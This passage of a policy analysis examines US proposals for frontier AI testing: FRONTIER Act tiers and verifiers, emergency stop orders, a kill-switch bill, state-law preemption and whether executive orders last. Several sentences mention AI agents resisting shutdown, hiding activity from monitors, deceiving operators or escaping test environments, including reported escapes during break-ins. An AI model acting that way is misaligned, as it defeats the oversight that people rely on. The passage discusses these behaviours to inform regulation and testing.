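Handing over weights and training data would also give spies an attractive target. Critics had the same worry about Biden's list of computing clusters. The Energy Department is better placed than most agencies to protect this material because its laboratories already guard nuclear weapon designs. But the bill would be safer if testers normally worked through the developer's own systems, as the Center does.

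### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft was 269 pages long and covered workforce training, fraud, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor to check the framework and their compliance with it. The Center would have licensed the auditors, and the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029.

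The draft drew objections immediately. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI found it inadequate. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) cited a widespread view that the draft was unlikely to get through committee. The sponsors then cut it down to the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the rules on frontier models and drops nearly everything else, including whistleblower protections and funding for the Center.

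It also replaces the draft's single revenue threshold with two larger tiers above a basic one:

| Tier | Company's size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
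| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The tiers leave a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. Suppose a startup raises $4 billion from investors, spends $3 billion on a frontier model and has earned only $20 million. Its low revenue keeps it in the lowest tier. It would have to publish any risk assessment it had conducted under its safety framework, but the bill doesn't require it to have a framework. The startup could therefore release the model and truthfully report that it had nothing to publish. Biden's order had much the same weakness.

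The bill does fix another problem with the Biden rules. It counts later fine-tuning as part of the original training run, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting the work in two. But the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

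Each year, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Requiring this assessment goes further than the White House Accord, under which a company can satisfy its auditor by following a weak policy.

A verifier would need a license and would start by sending the Under Secretary a plan of the tests and methods it intended to use. The developer would have to give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. The public would get a redacted copy of the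 report within 30 days of the developer receiving it.

The standard for "adequate" is weak because a developer only has to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a verifier put the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and a model that brought $10 billion in benefits would pass easily. Many people would refuse that risk, especially if most of the benefits went to someone else.

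Verification would also start late. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the rules. If the first verifier got its license in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might arrive that September. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin.

The bill does not mention NIST, although the Under Secretary could presumably use NIST's methods when writing the minimum requirements for assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had campaigned against the June draft, gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

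The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted new language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

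### Orders to stop or shut down a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before a release, but companies wouldn't need permission for an ordinary launch.

Suppose a verifier concludes on March 1 that an unreleased model could help someone shut down a regional power grid, and that the danger is imminent. The verifier must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if there isn't time. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 5, the developer has until March 15 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The provisional order expires by April 19. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary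 must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with new findings.

A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully defied it could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until a final order followed, it could challenge a provisional order there only on constitutional grounds, so the Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days with very little outside review. That is a long time in this industry, though the delay is easier to justify for a model that might cause mass deaths than for one that embarrasses an official.

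The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model mainly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this clause had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the export controls on its models were unenforceable. The Commerce Department might have answered that it was worried about foreign access, a different ground. The clause would also give companies a legal basis to resist the kind of quiet pressure that the NSA reportedly applies.

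Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act covers models that are already running. Large providers would have to maintain the ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after determining that a serious incident has occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to increasingly independent AI agents.

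The bill does not require testing before release, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If an agent escaped from a company's test, as happened in several of the summer's break-ins, the developer could claim that the exclusion applies. The government would have a good counterargument, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

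A shutdown order also can't disable copies of a model whose weights are already public, so a kill switch is a poor substitute for testing before release.

### The Senate draft and Cantwell's principles

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a broader power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The text was not public, but Reuters had spoken to two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. Developers would owe a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If its model were blocked, a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

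The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later favored a role for "independent judges".

Who runs the tests affects how a duty of care would work. If a company may choose its own tests, it can defend itself in court by showing that it ran reasonable ones and found no problems. If government experts test the model, the company has to respond to evidence it didn't produce.

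Cantwell, who was not part of those negotiations, published a framework on October 7 that would give NIST the largest role of any of these proposals. NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, including open ones, and update them as risks changed. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

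A committee aide told Roll Call that the work might be divided, with national security experts testing whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon and outside testers examining whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division makes sense because only the weapons tests need secret knowledge. Cantwell had gone further at an earlier hearing, where she wanted the national laboratories and other federal experts to lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

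The framework leaves enforcement, the hardest part, for later talks. Enforcing a NIST standard with fines would make a measurement agency's documents legally binding across the industry. Companies that now share problems freely with NIST's staff would then have reason to be more careful about what they disclose.

### The bill to put the Center into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also from Obernolte, is the most advanced of the 2026 bills. It would give the Center a permanent place in NIST's governing law but would not require anyone to conduct tests. At present, a Commerce Secretary can rename the Center or change its mission without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

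As introduced, the bill would mostly have the Center continue its current work. The director would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, assess foreign models, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. Publishing the results would be optional. The director would also get a seat in White House discussions of AI policy, which NIST lacked when the NSA took the lead on the June 2026 order.

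The bill denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". A developer could still refuse to sign an agreement, and the Center would have no power to intervene in a release it had concerns about.

Its confidentiality clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gave the Center to regulate the developer's related activities. This is close to the promise that makes pilots willing to report their mistakes. But if the Center relied on a developer's information to find that a model could help make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the Commerce Secretary may not use that finding to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte sponsored both bills, and Congress would need to reconcile them before passing both.

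The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. According to the committee's record, members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research.

The disagreement was about money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 and let the Center hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than usual. The Center's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the Center would need. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* supported an increase and said that even the amounts in the proposed amendments might be too low.

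In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a similar bill with Cantwell and two other senators in February 2026. The Office of Sen. Young (2026) also described the bill's standards as voluntary. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to put the testing unit, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law, but neither passed Congress. The idea attracts almost no opposition in committee, probably because it requires nothing of developers, but leaders have also had little reason to give it scarce floor time.

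### The bargain over state laws

A law that binds developers would almost certainly have to settle what happens to state AI laws. Many Republicans and technology companies want Congress to override, or preempt, them. Many Democrats want strong federal rules. The two sides could compromise on a law that does both.

Laws in California and New York are the main reason companies want a deal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

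New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state requires a developer to pass a government test or hire an outside auditor. Illinois passed its own frontier model bill shortly before the June draft came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

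Congress first considered overriding state laws without offering much in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, still argued that September that differing state laws help the biggest companies, which can afford the lawyers to comply with all of them.

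Trump tried to go around Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and told White House officials to draft legislation for a single national policy.

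The order could not cancel a state law. To block one, the government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and SB 53 conflicts with no federal statute on frontier testing because none exists. The order gave states and companies reason to expect lawsuits, but a lasting override would require Congress to pass a law.

The June draft would have set federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving state laws on the use of AI in place. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

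Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected people from harmful technology during two decades in which Congress stalled, and that the draft would stop them from responding to new dangers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats attacked the override, while Republicans warned that the regulation could undermine innovation.

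The FRONTIER Act narrows the override but makes it permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases.

Two parts of that text could produce years of litigation. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't "new" because they predate the federal law. A state could also require developers to disconnect their test environments from the internet, a requirement that doesn't clearly count as disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Developers would answer that Congress meant to leave one regulator in charge.

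Whether this is a good trade depends on the developer's size. For the largest developers, federal law would add an independent judgment of their safeguards and a power to stop a dangerous model, neither of which California or New York provides. For a smaller frontier developer, it could replace state incident rules with similar federal ones and add very little. The FRONTIER Act's permanent override is harder to defend than the three-year one in the June draft. The draft would have required Congress to show after three years that its rules were working if it wanted to keep the states out, while under the Act the states could regain their power only if Congress acted.

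### Objections about cost, incumbents and auditors

Opponents of a testing law worry most about its effect on small companies. This is a strong objection to the Risk Evaluation Act, which applies to developers regardless of their revenue. It defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A ten-person firm that adapted a very large open model to read medical records could have to join the Energy Department's program. If it didn't, it would be fined at least $1 million a day, and a judge could not set a lower fine.

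The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its fines have a maximum but no minimum, and its audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. McGuireWoods noted of the June draft that such rules don't apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work. But a flat maximum can be too low to deter large firms. A $1 million fine would equal about 22 days of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million over three years. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue brings in $100 million a day and might treat the same fine as a cost of doing business.

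Another objection, echoing JD Vance's suspicion of big developers, is that a law would require every developer to follow the largest companies' practices. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this objection because it requires developers to explain how they use "widely-accepted" industry practices and lets each choose its own risk thresholds. The companies with the most staff and the longest record will have written most of those practices.

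Supporters can reply that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements through public notice and comment, where small companies and critics could object. Cantwell's plan addresses the concern more fully, because the standards would be written by NIST, which doesn't sell a competing model. Neither process guarantees a fair result, because large companies can send more experts to every meeting and NIST depends on them for access to the models it needs to study.

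The audits may be weak because, under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The bill bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Licensed verifiers would face stricter rules. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time. A verifier would lose its license if models it approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were.

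The bill then weakens the incentive by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that later contributed to 200 deaths, the victims' families could hold it liable only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. Congress could address that risk more carefully by capping damages or requiring insurance.

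The threat to revoke a testing firm's license may also be less serious than it sounds. If only two firms were licensed and five developers needed assessments, revoking either license would leave several developers unable to comply, so officials would be tempted to forgive a bad assessment. The government could avoid this by keeping its own testing team, which is one practical reason to fund the Center even if private firms do most of the routine work.

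A more fundamental objection is that current tests may be too unreliable to determine whether a company can sell its product, although none of the published bills specifies a test or passing score.

### What the November 2026 elections change

All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The coalition is the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group that hopes for more attention to consumer protection.

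Democratic committee leaders could hold hearings on stricter bills and would probably demand more in exchange for overriding state laws. Democrats' criticism of the June draft suggests they would want stronger duties, a shorter override, or both. Cantwell's framework gives some idea of what those duties might be. According to Roll Call, it could set the tone if she returned as chair of the Commerce Committee in a Democratic Senate.

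A majority isn't enough to pass a law, though, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Before the election, AI Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness to AI framework* reported that Republicans would need at least seven Democrats, and Democrats will now need Republicans. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported, but it badly wants a single national rule. If Democrats insist on compulsory tests, overriding state laws is probably the most valuable thing they can offer in exchange for Trump's signature.

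## Whether testing rules can last without a statute

If Congress and the president can't agree on a testing law in 2027, federal AI testing will still depend on executive orders, budget office directives and agreements with companies. A later president can change any of these without a vote in Congress. Supporters of a statute think tests that take years to develop need a more stable basis. People who prefer orders and agreements accept that risk so that the rules can be updated as quickly as the models change.

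Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, while agencies were still carrying it out, and the result is the best evidence on whether testing rules can last without a statute. Developers' duty to report ended that day, but most of the government's testing work continued.

### What revoking an order undoes

An executive order doesn't expire when the president who signed it leaves office. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that a new president can normally revoke one immediately and without consulting the other branches. According to advice to Congress quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a president can also immediately tell agencies to withdraw discretionary guidance, but repealing a final regulation requires a set procedure and can take a long time.

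Suppose a president orders NIST to write a red-teaming guide and the Commerce Department to make companies follow it. The next president revokes the order after NIST has published the guide but before Commerce has finished its regulation. The guide stays on NIST's website, because Congress had already given NIST the power to write it, but no company has to follow it. The draft regulation never had legal force, so Commerce can stop working on it. If Commerce had finished the regulation under a power Congress gave it, companies would have had to keep complying until Commerce repealed it or a court struck it down.

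Even a finished regulation can lose its effect quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights and gave companies until May 15 to comply. In May, the official in charge told staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Freifeld (2026) reported in March that the Trump administration had also withdrawn its latest planned replacement. A former official thought this reflected disagreements within the administration.

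### What ended, what changed and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a single order that canceled more than 70 Biden-era actions. That order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), also directed White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the canceled orders. It gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

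Three days later Trump signed a second order, which dealt only with AI. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" work that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. It gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda, but OMB took 70.

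| Item | Date | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training runs and test results | October 30, 2023 | Ended on January 20, 2025 | The instruction to demand reports came from the order |
| Commerce's proposed rule on quarterly reports | September 11, 2024 | Never took effect | A proposal binds nobody |
| NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1 | Second draft in January 2025 | Apparently unfinished in December 2026 | No law required NIST to finish it |
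| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | March and September 2024 | In force until OMB replaced them in April 2025 | They were OMB's own directives, and a 2020 law requires guidance on agencies' AI |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | New name and narrower mandate in June 2025 | The Commerce Department created it and could reorganize it |
| National security memorandum NSM-25 | October 2024 | In force until June 5, 2026 | It was a separate presidential document |
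| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Continued, on terms the parties later renegotiated | They were contracts |
| NIST's generative AI profile | July 26, 2024 | Still on NIST's website in 2026 | NIST had finished it and its use was voluntary |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 26, 2023 | Continued, with a draft successor in December 2026 | A statute required it before Biden's order existed |
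| Agencies' AI inventories | December 2022 | Continued | Only Congress can repeal a statute |

Contract clauses that agencies had already signed also continued until the contracts closed, according to Precision Federal, a government contractor.

Only the reporting duty had bound developers that sold nothing to the government. Its implementation stopped immediately, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. Commerce had already collected the first answers to its mandatory survey by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Commerce also kept its older power to survey industries under the Defense Production Act, so it could probably have sent the same questions again in 2025, but the new president did not want the answers.

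The rules for agencies lasted much better. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in effect in July 2025, including NIST's duties to support technical standards and keep its risk framework up to date. All applied to federal bodies.

### Whether federal testing stopped and came back

Many people describe the second Trump administration as having abandoned AI oversight in 2025 and returned to it in 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the June 2026 order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. That is a fair description of the administration's tone, but what developers had to do changed in a different way:

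| What a developer had to do | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs to Commerce | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Let NIST's testing unit examine models | Voluntary, two developers | Voluntary, two developers | Voluntary, at least five developers |
| Let security agencies examine models before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a request for up to 30 days |
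| Pass a federal test before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The administration ended mandatory reporting and has not brought it back. Voluntary testing never stopped, and the Center published its first DeepSeek report in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the order broadly continued the government's voluntary approach, with more attention to security and less to safety.

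Some of the most visible changes were only in wording. Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the testing unit's name, for example, but the Commerce Department kept the unit as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

In June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25, a less visible change that mattered more to NIST. The Center's role as main contact then rested only on that Commerce Department statement, which the next secretary could withdraw. NIST therefore lost formal standing in the same week that news reports said the government was taking testing more seriously.

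The government became more willing to intervene in 2026. It put security agencies in charge of a new review and used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* called the June order a "notable evolution" that did not abandon the administration's opposition to regulation, which seems about right. The export controls were a larger departure, but they did not require testing.

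### The case for rules that a president can change

Executive orders can work quickly. OMB was already more than two years late with its guidance on agencies' use of AI when Biden's order gave it 150 days to issue it. OMB did so on March 28, 2024, the day it was due. GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. These mostly concerned management and staffing, which are easier than developing a test for biological weapons risk, but they show that agencies take a president's deadlines seriously.

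Speed matters more when the risk is new, and a president can act faster than Congress. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 within months of learning what Claude Mythos could do to widely used software. The House bill on frontier models, introduced that July, was still in committee in December. A president can also correct a mistake quickly, for example by issuing a new order to lengthen the 30-day review if it proves too short for a useful test.

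Some executive orders last for decades. Richards traces how presidents have controlled the cost of federal regulations. Gerald Ford required agencies to assess the effect of new rules on inflation, and Ronald Reagan required benefits to outweigh costs. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order but kept many of its basic features, and later presidents built on Clinton's version. Two AI orders from Trump's first term, one on AI research and standards and one on agencies' use of AI, survived four years under Biden, and GAO drew on both in its 2025 count of current requirements.

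Other orders change with the party in power. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009.

The parties disagreed about the union notice, but every president wants some control over agencies' rules. Biden's reporting duty was more like the notice, since it burdened private companies and many Republicans opposed it from the start. An executive order can therefore be a fragile way to impose duties on developers, even though it can be reasonably durable for governing how agencies test their own AI.

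### What reversals cost

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days. The Commerce Department took 317 of those days to propose its permanent reporting rule, and the comment period closed 101 days before Trump took office. If a president orders a regulation in the third year of a term, it may not be finished before the term ends.

Reversals can also make preparation more expensive. Suppose a company considers spending $6 million on a testing laboratory that will be useful for five years. If the rule that requires it lasts that long, the laboratory costs $1.2 million for each year of compliance. If the rule lasts 15 months, as Biden's order did, the cost is $4.8 million a year. The company could still get some value from the laboratory by using it for its own tests, but it would have a good reason to rent equipment or wait until after the next election.

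Rules can also change within one administration. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew the draft order with the 90-day review in May 2026, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House. A developer that had changed its release schedule for that review would have had to change it again within weeks.

The evidence that reversals harmed the agencies' work is mixed. A change in priorities is the most likely reason NIST never finished its misuse guidance, but the guidance was already late under Biden. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025, though directors often leave when a new president takes office.

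The number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five after the revocation, which supports the view that testing can last without a statute. If losing the federal mandate had discouraged testing in general, fewer companies should have been willing to take part.

Those companies had other reasons to keep testing, however. Several wanted federal contracts, and all had an interest in good relations with the administration. California's SB 53 also used Biden's computing threshold, so staff who had learned to track training runs for the federal government could do much the same work for the state. If Congress overrides such state laws without creating an equally durable federal requirement, companies will lose that reason to continue the work. Developers generally don't publish their testing budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them cut back on testing during 2025.

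### What a statute would leave open

A statute would make a testing duty harder to revoke, but Congress would still have to fund the work and officials would still have to do it. NIST's experience with its risk framework is fairly encouraging, since it published the framework only 25 days after the deadline in the National AI Initiative Act. Funding was less secure, because the act's funding schedule ended with fiscal 2025, while the duty to update the framework has no end date.

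OMB was far later with its guidance on agencies' AI, and many agencies fell behind too. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met AI requirements in law and executive orders. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations in total, and the other 16 had carried out none.

Executive orders have the same weakness. Executive Order 14409 relies on money agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for the order's new cybersecurity clearinghouse.

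An administration that disliked a testing law could also weaken it without repealing it. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to give the Center 30 days of access before release. The Commerce Secretary could leave the director's job vacant, assign three people to the tests and never seek a fine. Companies would still have to hand over their models, but the Center might have time to run only a few automated benchmarks.

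Congress could make testing rules harder to undo by paying for the tests with fees from developers, letting state attorneys general enforce the access requirement, or setting a firm deadline that a court could order an agency to meet. Both of Trump's January 2025 orders, by contrast, contain a standard clause under which they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Congress could also base a statute on an existing executive order. Richards describes how it did this with sanctions on Russia, writing measures from several executive orders into a statute that set the conditions for ending the sanctions. It could do the same with the 30-day review once agencies have learned which parts work. The statute could require access and let officials choose the tests, which they could then change without another vote in Congress. This would preserve most of the flexibility that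 supporters of orders want, because the tests are likely to go out of date much sooner than the need for access.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a public list of frontier models showing when federal testers got access to each one, how long they had before its release, and whether the developer had removed its safeguards. If the list left out test results, it would reveal little to a rival or a foreign government.

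Even if testers got adequate access to 18 of the 20 frontier models released in a year, the result would be poor if the other two came from a company that was short of money and had refused every request. A statute would add little to voluntary agreements if access remained nearly complete through a change of president and another dispute like the one over Anthropic's models in June 2026. If companies dropped out when they fell behind or quarreled with the government, the case for a legal duty would be strong. The next scheduled change of president is on January 20, 2029, so the list would have to start well before then to provide a comparison.

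## Whether one body should set standards, run tests and publish results

Carrying out a testing rule involves four jobs: writing the standard, including the score that counts as dangerous; running the test; judging what the result means for the model; and deciding how much of the result to publish.

Suppose a standard treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and a model solves 19 in one run and 21 in the next. An office that sets the standard, runs the tests, judges the results and publishes them can settle the question quickly, perhaps by counting the higher score, and nobody outside will know that it came up. If one body writes the standard and another judges the results, the second has to ask the first for a ruling, which takes longer but leaves a record.

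Having one body set standards, run tests and publish results has advantages in a field this young. Testers who see a model exploit a badly written task can fix the task the same week, and a small office can't afford a separate team for each job. But a body that checks its own work tends to miss its mistakes, and it can adjust a threshold to get the result it wants.

### Who does each job now

| Job | The Center's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
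|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | The Center, which also builds many of its own benchmarks | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and others |
| Run the test | The Center, sometimes with other agencies | Several agencies, with the NSA in a leading role |
| Judge the result | The Center describes the risk; the developer decides what to do | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
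| Publish the result | The Center, within the limits of its agreements | Nobody has a duty to publish |

The Center's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is an example of one body setting standards, running tests and publishing results. The Center built five of the nine benchmarks used to score models' capabilities, as well as the three private tests used for agent hijacking and for harmful cyber and biology requests. OpenAI built two of the other capability benchmarks, and its own GPT-5.5 was among the models compared. GPT-5.5 scored below both of Anthropic's models on those two, so there is no sign that OpenAI benefited.

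Outsiders could check some of this work because it was published. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gave likely reasons. It also reproduced two results reported by the developer, Z.ai, to check its own setup for errors.

Outsiders cannot repeat the Center's most pointed finding about GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center put it well below the older Opus 4.6, based on a programming test that it keeps private. Keeping the test private keeps its questions out of training data, but it also means readers have to trust that the Center wrote a fair test.

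A mistake by the Center matters less than one by the NSA, whose judgment determines whether the government asks a developer for early access.

### Outside assessors for the NSA's threshold

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, argued that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. In Liu's view, the framework is less credible because no outside expert with the right technical skills can catch an error.

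This criticism is mostly right, though it slightly overstates the NSA's power over the standard, because the order has the agency set the threshold jointly with Treasury and CISA. The NSA's director alone makes the designation, and the agency probably has the most influence over the threshold because it has far more expertise in hacking than Treasury does.

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which are private, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. One of them would assess the evaluation, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

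These laboratories don't depend on AI developers for money, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would have no stake in whether a model gets the label. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable for these reasons.

Time could be the harder constraint. If the NSA spent 20 days on a model and the laboratory then needed 15 to repeat the work, they would overrun the 30-day window by five days. They could avoid this by testing at the same time, or by having the laboratory check the NSA's logs and rerun only a sample of the tasks.

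A bigger weakness is that the proposal would make assessors independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and would choose the assessors. The NSA already sponsors one candidate, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that relies on the NSA for future work may hesitate to tell it that a threshold makes no sense. Choosing an Energy Department laboratory would reduce that problem, as would requiring the assessor to send any disagreement to someone outside the Defense Department.

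Liu's other proposal would be easier to adopt. The order lets some organizations get powerful models early as "trusted partners", but there are no explicit public criteria for who qualifies. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. A water utility that the government turned down could then see which qualifications it lacked, and the list should reveal very little about any model.

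### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists the day before the White House Accord, addresses a different conflict of interest. Developers can currently choose the outside firms that examine their models. In the paper, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job.

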